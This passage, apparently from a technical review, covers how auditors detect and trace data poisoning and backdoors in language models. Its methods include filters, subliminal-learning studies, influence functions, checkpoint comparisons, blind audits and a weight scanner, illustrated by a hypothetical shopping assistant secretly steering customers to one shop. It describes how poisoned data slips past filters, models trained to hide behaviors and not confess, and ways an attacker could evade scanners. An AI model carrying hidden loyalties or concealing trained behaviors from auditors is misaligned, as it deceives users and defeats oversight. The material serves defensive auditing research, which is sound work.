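exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and garbled text scores high. The cost is one pass over the corpus with a model, which can be a small one.

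Simple filters can catch planted documents that an attacker has not tried to disguise. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted such documents, ran an existing quality classifier on them, and found that it marked every one as low quality.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters on poisoned examples in three datasets, and both failed. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged up to 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned examples were typically less surprising than the clean ones. The other filter looked for examples on which a partly trained model still made large errors, but the model had learned the poisoned examples unusually well. In two of the datasets, practically every poisoned example had a lower error than every clean one.

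A filter that looked for unusually *small* errors would therefore have separated the examples almost perfectly. But the experiment compared poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. A real corpus contains a lot of innocent text that a model predicts very easily, including licenses, menus and cookie notices, so the filter would also flag a huge amount of clean text. The auditor would also have to know in advance whether to look for unusually small or unusually large errors.

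Other methods look for outliers in a model's internal representations. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called spectral signatures. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, hᵢ. The method subtracts the average, μ, finds the direction v along which the documents differ most, and removes the documents with the largest values of (v · (hᵢ − μ))². If enough poisoned documents form a distinct cluster, v will tend to point towards it. In a fine-tuning set with a few thousand examples, 250 poisoned ones might be enough, but in a corpus of 9.3 billion documents they would have practically no influence on v, which would reflect a much larger difference, such as the one between prose and code.

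### Classifiers and language models that read each document

A classifier trained to recognize planted text, or a language model instructed to look for it, can use a document's meaning as well as its statistics. It processes one document at a time and returns a score or a verdict, and a language model can also output an explanation. The computation required depends on the model's size, at about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token read, compared with about six for each token in training. Reading 9.3 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about half as much computation as pretraining a model of that size on 5.9 trillion tokens. A large company could pay for this, but few outside auditors could.

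The more serious difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the reader has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. On 9.3 billion documents, it will flag about 9.3 million clean ones. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 37,000 will be poisoned. To get the false alarms down to 250, the reader could wrongly flag only one clean document in about 37 million.

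Elazar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they searched for personal information, which is much easier to define than a planted behavior. They wrote patterns to find phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, then checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand. In RedPajama, only 30% of the supposed IP addresses were real.

Checking the 9.3 million flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take 78 people a year. That is expensive but possible for a government or a rich company. It probably wouldn't resolve much in the Northgate case, because the reviewers would still see one conversation at a time.

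A developer still preparing the data has an easier job than an auditor. The developer can delete all 9.3 million flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, without finding out which were poisoned. The auditor has a finished model and has to say whether someone planted something in it.

Even for the developer, a filter has to be extraordinarily accurate. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example in which a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, must get past the filter. The attacker therefore has to insert a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removes 99% instead, 29 million tokens will do. (Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which would raise both figures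 by nearly half.)

This is a good argument against relying on a filter, but a filter is still worth having because it forces the attacker to place 250,000 documents on the web instead of 250. If the attacker places only 250, the filter has a 78% chance of removing them all.

The calculation also assumes no false positives, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. If that were true, the attack would be easy to discover, because the filter's rejects would consist only of 249,750 poisoned documents. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, those documents would be mixed in with about 87 million clean ones. An auditor would still have reason to ask for the rejects, because they may contain a thousand times as much evidence of an attack as the data the developer trained on. A release that includes only the filtered text leaves them out.

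### Subliminal learning

All these searches rely on planted material having some visible connection to the behavior it causes. But in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that look unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, devised by Cloud and colleagues. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers, and a "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favorite animal, although anyone who inspected the training data would have found only numbers.

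A short calculation shows how this can happen when the student and the teacher start from the same weights, w. The teacher's weights are w + d, where the small change d includes its love of cats. Let J be the matrix that says how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this movement is towards the teacher, take its dot product with d:

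d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is about cats. The student is indirectly and imperfectly copying the teacher's weights, and it can pick up the preference in the process.

The calculation works only for models with the same starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore treats shared starting weights as a requirement. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. Using small Pythia and OLMo models, they trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than all the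 control students, whose teachers had no bias.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
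| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

So the trait can pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's language had begun to deteriorate.

How the student trains also matters. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, one model named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions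 between training and testing.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that hidden traits typically don't transfer when all the weights are free to change. Restricting the change makes transfer stronger, and so does adding more data. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes too far, but the effect does look fragile. A developer who trains all the weights of one model on filtered numbers from an unrelated model probably faces little risk of *accidental* transfer of this kind.

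Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that planted preferences survived all 11 data-level defenses they tested.

On-policy distillation can transfer a trait without planting anything in the training text. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Even if a developer published every word the student trained on, an auditor could not detect the preference from that text, because it came from the teacher, which the developer may not have disclosed.

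### Provenance records and comparisons between datasets

The main reply to all this is that reading documents one at a time is the wrong way to search for planted material. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from with audits of whole datasets and of the finished model.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers keep the web address and date of each pretraining document, the name of the model that produced each piece of synthetic data, and a log of every later change. These records let an auditor group documents by origin. If the shopping company had recorded who wrote each fine-tuning conversation, the auditor could sort the conversations by author and find one employee whose customers kept ending up at Northgate, even though no single conversation was suspicious.

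Many existing datasets don't let auditors trace documents to their source. Elazar and colleagues could count web domains in only five of their ten corpora, because the others lacked web addresses. Source records can also be unreliable, because an outside attacker can spread documents over many websites and an employee with enough access can change the name on a conversation.

Whole datasets can reveal patterns that no individual document contains. Tang and colleagues replaced the biased teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In those cases an auditor could in principle detect something odd by comparing how often each number occurs with its frequency in an unbiased teacher's output. In OLMo models only 5% to 36% remained, so the same comparison would miss more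 of the signal.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, go further and recover a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They take several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher, and fine-tune a fresh copy of one base model on each. Dataset j changes the weights by Δⱼ. For any direction v in the space of weights, let cⱼ = Δⱼ · v, the amount that dataset j moves the model that way. They then measure how inconsistent the datasets are about that direction:

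ρ(v) = variance of cⱼ / (mean of cⱼ)².

ρ should be high for a skill such as programming, which some datasets teach much more than others, and low for a trait that the teacher imprints on everything. To find the trait, the method takes the average change and shrinks it in the directions where the datasets disagree. Egan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share of the result that points away from the trait is at most about the square of the ratio between the trait's ρ and the smallest ρ of any skill. If the trait's ρ is a tenth of that smallest ρ, the share is at most about 1%.

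The auditor can then amplify the direction in a model and see what the model talks about. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, models with the direction amplified brought up the teacher's favorite animal in answer to unrelated questions. The method requires one fine-tuning run for each dataset, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. It also requires several varied datasets from a single teacher, so the auditor needs a record of which model generated which data.

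The method always returns *some* direction, even when there is no hidden trait, and the published tests cover only animal preferences. It also depends on the trait being present in much the same way in every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which transfers erratically poses little threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That argument is reasonable for a general preference, but less so for a backdoor, which an attacker might put into only one of the datasets and which is meant to stay hidden almost all the time. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It reports nearly perfect detection of one class of hidden traits in the setting it tested, but resorts to provenance and governance for behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

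## Tracing a model's behavior back to its training data

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave has more evidence to work from than one who searches the data without an example. For example, a customer might complain that the shopping assistant sent them to Northgate for a tent that two other shops sold for less. The auditor then has the customer's message and the assistant's answer, and wants to know which training documents, if any, caused that answer.

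### Looking for the model's words in the data

The quickest thing to try is a search for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B it covers every stage of training. It runs on an infini-gram index and has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
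2. Keep the unusual stretches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Long stretches and rare words both make the product small.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge excerpts from the same document.
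5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score, by the distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

In the first step, OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each starting position with a single search, so it doesn't have to check every stretch of the response separately. A response of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, contains about 105,000 stretches. Each search looks up the text from the starting position to the end of the response. That full text is almost never in the training data, but the index is in alphabetical order, so the search ends where the text would have been. One of the two neighboring entries there shares the longest possible opening with it. The first three steps together take about 4.5 seconds.

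OLMoTrace might work well on the Northgate complaint if the assistant reused a sentence from the employee's conversations. It would show the sentence in up to ten of those conversations, with the surrounding text, and an auditor who read them might notice that every customer mentioned a long weekend. But it would probably return harmless pages about tents if the assistant gave the same advice in new words.

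*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which renaming the variables in code was enough to disrupt tracing. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, so for passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first.

A match does not show that a document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. A model might write "free returns within 30 days" because of a million web pages, and ten of them chosen at random explain very little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference, but an auditor usually wants to know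 about the decision.

### Influence functions

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given output. The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents in turn. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

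I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and q is the query, which consists of the Northgate answer and the message that prompted it. L is the trained model's loss on a text, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list with one entry for each weight. H, the Hessian, is a square table of how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over all n training examples. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products to get a single number.

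The formula comes from asking where the weights would have ended up without z. In a fully trained model, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Taking z away leaves an imbalance of ∇L(z)/n, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the change in the weights that restores the balance:

Δ ≈ H⁻¹∇L(z)/n.

The loss on the query then changes by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ, which equals I(z, q)/n. A large positive score therefore means the model would have been less likely to give the Northgate answer without z.

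For a language model, H is far too big to calculate. A model with 7 billion weights has an H with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid calculating H in full. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar compresses the gradients and replaces H with a table of which compressed entries tend to be large together. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of H by combining two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million.

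The auditor still needs a gradient for every candidate document, and calculating one takes about as much computation as training on the document once. Scoring a whole corpus would therefore take roughly as much computation as the original training run, so researchers usually score a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues used a sample of 5 million sentences.

The formula itself is also open to doubt, because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers normally stop well before that. The usual mathematical corrections change what the formula estimates. Removing one example at a time is also a poor test when many examples have the same effect. If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor, a model trained without one of them will almost certainly still have it, so the true effect of removing any single document is close to zero, even though together they are the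 whole cause.

### How accurate attribution is

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three methods on small models whose training data they controlled. They picked out every sentence they could find with a particular property, trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Those sentences were the likely cause of the correct answers, so a good method should rank them near the top.

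Results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right construction. The best figure was 51% for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. On reflexive pronouns, plain keyword search beat all the methods with a perfect score.

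To get these figures, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by how much more each one influenced a correct sentence than a nearly identical wrong one. They say such pairs are unavailable in realistic use, but an auditor could often make one by copying the assistant's answer and replacing "Northgate" with another shop's name.

Some of the apparent misses were reasonable, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The misses on facts are more worrying. In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of K-FAC's top examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Also, 22% of the top examples were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their decision to scale all gradients to the same length, which gives very short texts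 too much weight.

Repetition makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made-up facts. The attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. The effect of repetition is a problem for auditors because an attacker who wants a backdoor to work will repeat it in the training data.

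Yu and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. They replaced it with −log(p/(1 − p)), and the two gradients have a simple relationship:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p))).

When the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual gradient is only 1% of the new one, so the tokens the model has learned best hardly count. The BenchDoor experiments found that models often learn poisoned text unusually well, so an auditor who uses the usual loss may miss it. Yu and colleagues also scored each document by its few most influential tokens instead of averaging over all of them. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test, they raised the share found by one method from 1% to 100%.

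Made-up facts are easier to trace than most things a model learns, but Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark. They retrained models without the documents that each method ranked highest, and the new loss improved results by up to 4.9 times. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data by making changes such as "Italy" to "Canada". Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the false answers less common, and attribution methods identified better examples to remove than simpler baselines did.

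*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples which fail to plant a backdoor on their own can plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task, so no list of individually responsible examples would fully explain the backdoor. For now, an auditor should treat a high influence score as a reason to investigate a document, not as proof that the document caused the behavior.

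### Finding when the behavior appeared

Intermediate checkpoints offer a simpler way to narrow the search. The auditor gives each checkpoint the same prompts, with and without the suspected trigger, and looks for the point where the answers begin to differ. If the behavior persists once it appears, the auditor can instead test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the training run, and repeat. Eight tests are enough for the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model.

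In the paper that introduced the *Pythia* models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared checkpoints to find when a model starts to do better on questions about things its training text mentions often. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this pattern appeared only after 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly never developed it.

With a model like Olmo 3, it makes sense to start by testing the model at each stage of training, since Ettinger and colleagues set out to publish every stage. If the assistant favors Northgate after fine-tuning but not before, the auditor can probably set aside trillions of tokens of web text and read the fine-tuning conversations. This isn't certain, because a base model does not behave like an assistant. A poisoned web page could have taught it something that only showed once fine-tuning had taught it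 to answer customers.

Checkpoints may also reveal a backdoor that is hard to detect in the finished model. As a comparison for their politically loyal models, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a politician whenever its input contained a particular phrase about a sunset. The backdoor appeared suddenly. It began to work somewhere between 640 and 832 training examples, and by 896 it worked every time. At about 1,024 examples, the model also made the declaration in 21% of cases *without* the trigger, but by 16,000 examples that rate had fallen to 1%.

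An auditor with a checkpoint from the right moment could therefore have found this backdoor with ordinary questions, without guessing the trigger. This is a strong argument for publishing frequent checkpoints from fine-tuning as well as pretraining. But the approach won't always work. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger mainly studied took the full set of about 60,000 training examples to develop, and the model had learned from examples of when not to show it.

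### Retraining with the suspect data changed

Once the auditor has suspects, the most convincing test is to train the model again without them. There is no need to start from the beginning. The auditor loads a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, with its optimizer state, and continues with the same text in the same order, except that the suspect documents are missing or altered. If the behavior no longer appears, those documents are very likely the cause. (The auditor should also repeat the segment with nothing changed, because even identical recipes can give slightly different models.)

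Biderman and colleagues carried out an early experiment of this kind to study gender bias. They took Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, and repeated that last 7% with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this with the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

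Two tests measured the effect. WinoBias checks whether a model matches occupations with stereotypical pronouns. Every retrained model did so less than the original, and the largest switched from favoring stereotypes to going against them. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias on this test also fell, most clearly in the larger models, though the measurements were noisy. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

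Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. But the experiment does not show where the original bias came from. The models had already been trained on 93% of their text, and the new pronouns may only have counteracted what they learned from it. An auditor tracing a backdoor has the same problem. Removing poisoned documents from the last 7% of training does nothing about any in the first 93%, so it is important to find out when the behavior appeared before choosing a checkpoint to retrain from.

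Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by training their models from scratch with and without the relevant sentences. For words like "anymore", accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect on facts was much smaller. Removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model lost 261 facts but must have gained about 160 others. The researchers attribute some of the gains to the multiple-choice format, since a model that has never read about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

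The researchers trained each model only once, and the two versions received their training text in different orders, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The results are still a useful warning. If a behavior persists after the suspect documents are removed, those documents may not have caused it, or the model may have learned the same behavior from other text that the auditor did not think to remove.

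Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review larger experiments in which developers removed training data to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. The results are mixed. Filtering greatly reduced what some models knew about biological risks, but one version did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The protection seems to last longer when filtering removes a whole field of science than when it targets a simple tendency such as toxicity. A preference for Northgate is also a tendency, but removing the employee's conversations should work much better than filtering out toxic text, which is all over the web, because those conversations are probably the only training data that teaches the model to prefer Northgate before long weekends.

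### Audits in which nobody knows the answer

All these methods begin with a suspicious behavior. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find one without being told what it was. As Lamerton and Roger summarize the experiment, "red" teams trained models with hidden objectives, and "blue" teams with different amounts of access tried to discover them. Under realistic conditions, asking the model directly never worked. Methods that used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret, recovered hidden objectives.

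Using sparse autoencoders requires the weights, so that success is evidence that weight access is useful, but it doesn't show what the training data would add. Measuring that would require giving two teams the same weights and only one of them the data. Two experiments from 2026 each provide part of this comparison.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared questioning a model with examining its internals, both without the training data. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations. Others learned it from documents describing it, an idea taken from Marks's experiment. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then studied each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

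With ordinary chat, the investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviors. The best result, 58%, came from a tool in which another model wrote varied openings for the suspect to continue. Tools that looked inside the model did worse than that. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On those that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. So for this investigator, access to the weights added little to clever questioning. (A stronger investigator might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes had useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion from it.)

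Lamerton and Roger, whose questioning methods had mostly failed, also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was.

| Share of the training set that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

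These numbers are very small, but this is the clearest evidence here that data access can reveal something that questioning the model misses. An auditor would need to read only a handful of conversations to find a poisoned one. The test was also easy, because the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. A poisoned conversation that recommended a tent shop would not get the highest rating. And if only 250 conversations in 100,000 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have a 22% chance of including at least one.

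### Scanning the weights alone

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's weights, but its users don't need the training data or the trigger. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then has it generate text from there under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples they were trained on, including the trigger.

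The scanner collects the strings that keep recurring in this text and tries pieces of them as triggers, placing each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs that a piece is a trigger: the model gives it little attention while processing the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the output is very different from the normal answer. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token did so about half the time.

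Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger always produced the same hostile sentence, and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

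The test on insecure code was also a little easier than it sounds, because the scanner used a program that looks for security flaws in code to decide whether a candidate had changed the model's behavior. Someone scanning for a dishonest shopping assistant would first have to think of a different check.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defense among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases. They say an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase, which would make partial guesses at the trigger useless.

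Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's basic idea, not the full scanner, but a scanner can't analyze examples that the model doesn't write. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behavior. They succeeded on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

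Hughes, Xing and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted. They tested several ways to recover triggers from the weights, and the best one succeeded 42% of the time. It was easier to tell that something was wrong with a model, because the backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test moved by as much as ten points and many tokens other than the triggers also switched off their safety training. A more careful attacker could probably avoid such obvious signs.

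The weights may contain more information than current methods can use. In all eight models that defeated Khilar's method, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places it examined. The attacker had only made something else score higher overall. A better rule for combining the scores might have caught these models, although the attacker could then train against the new rule.

### Whether an auditor needs the data

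The Microsoft scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests without any training data, so the data is not always necessary for finding a planted behavior. But the scanner depends on the model repeating poisoned examples, so in a way it recovers some of the data. Published data would help most with backdoors for which this recovery fails. It would also help with narrow loyalties like those Lamerton and Roger planted, where reading a few conversations revealed more than questioning the model did.

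Hughes and colleagues call it "easy" to check training data for backdoors, which is one reason they assume that a competent attacker would keep the data from the auditor. It may be easy when the fine-tuning set is small and the auditor has something specific to look for, but the false alarms alone make it very hard to check trillions of tokens of web text without a specific target.

Finding the *cause* of a behavior, however, does require the training data. Suppose a scan of the shopping assistant's weights finds the phrase "before the long weekend". The auditor knows that the phrase leads to Northgate, but not whether anyone intended it. Perhaps Northgate holds a famous sale before every long weekend and the model learned about it from honest news stories. With the data, the auditor can look for evidence of both explanations, then retrain the model without the employee's conversations to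 see whether the behavior disappears.

Auditors also need the exact data that the model was trained on. *ToxScreen* (2026), the paper that reports Hughes and colleagues' results, points out that an attacker may delete the poisoned examples after training. An auditor who then found nothing about Northgate in the remaining data might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the behavior by accident.

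## Why retraining from the same recipe gives a different model

An auditor who has the exact training data could try to check the developer's account of training directly by training the model again and comparing the new weights with the released ones. But with ordinary training software, the two sets of weights almost never match exactly, even when the developer has declared everything honestly.

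### Where two runs start to differ

The simplest reason is a different random seed. An auditor can copy the developer's seed, but there may be more than one. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, explains that a program may draw random numbers from PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, each with its own seed.

A new seed can change the training examples themselves, as well as the starting weights and the order of the documents. The software that trained Pythia shuffles the documents, then joins them and cuts the text into pieces. As van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues point out in *PolyPythias* (2025), a new seed therefore gives the model pieces of text that no other run contains.

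Even if the auditor gets all of this right, training can still vary because many processors share the work. Each GPU calculates a gradient for its own part of the text, and the GPUs' results are then added together. The cores inside each GPU do something similar on a smaller scale. In some operations, each core adds its number to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first and can change from run to run.

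*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that repeating the same calculation inside a model normally gives the same result when the model is only producing text. Results commonly vary in training, when the software calculates gradients for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. One widely used version of this gradient calculation avoids the problem but does 40% more arithmetic. PyTorch's fast versions are nondeterministic by default.

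The choice of kernel can also change the result. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. There are usually many kernels for the same operation, and the software tries to pick a fast one. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, show that the way a kernel divides up the work determines which numbers it adds first, so two kernels can give different answers even if each gives the same answer every time.

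An auditor with a different type of GPU will probably use different kernels. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model on three types of Nvidia GPU. They used the same software version and seed and turned on the library's deterministic settings, but the runs still diverged.

### Why the order of addition matters

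These differences in order matter because computers don't add exactly. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4.

(a + b) + c: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding 4 again gives 1230.

a + (b + c): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

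The true answer is 1238. In the first order the computer rounds away each 4 separately, while in the second the two 4s together are large enough to affect the rounded sum. Real computers round in binary, but the effect is the same. Three digits is also roughly realistic, since training often uses a format called bfloat16, which keeps the equivalent of between two and three decimal digits.

More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should add up to zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

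Rounding makes two training runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions, since the same additions in the same order always give the same bits. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical.

### How training amplifies tiny differences

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such differences grow. They started three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and settings, two on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. After a single step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs. The distance between two runs was 0.00025% of the size of the weights after that step and about 2% by step 100. The two runs on the same machine were almost as far apart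 as runs on different machines.

A model with only one weight, w, is enough to show how a gap can grow. Each training step changes w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. Suppose the weight in a second run is larger by a tiny amount δ. Its gradient is then larger by about hδ, where h is the curvature of the loss, so after one step the gap is

δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ.

The gap shrinks if the weight is in a broad valley of the loss, where h is positive, and widens if it is near the top of a hill, where h is negative. With ηh = −0.1, a hundred steps would make the gap nearly 14,000 times larger. A real model has billions of weights, and small gaps usually grow in at least some directions.

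*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training a network twice, identically except for the last binary digit of one starting weight. The finished models differed about as much as they did with any other source of nondeterminism, including a different seed.

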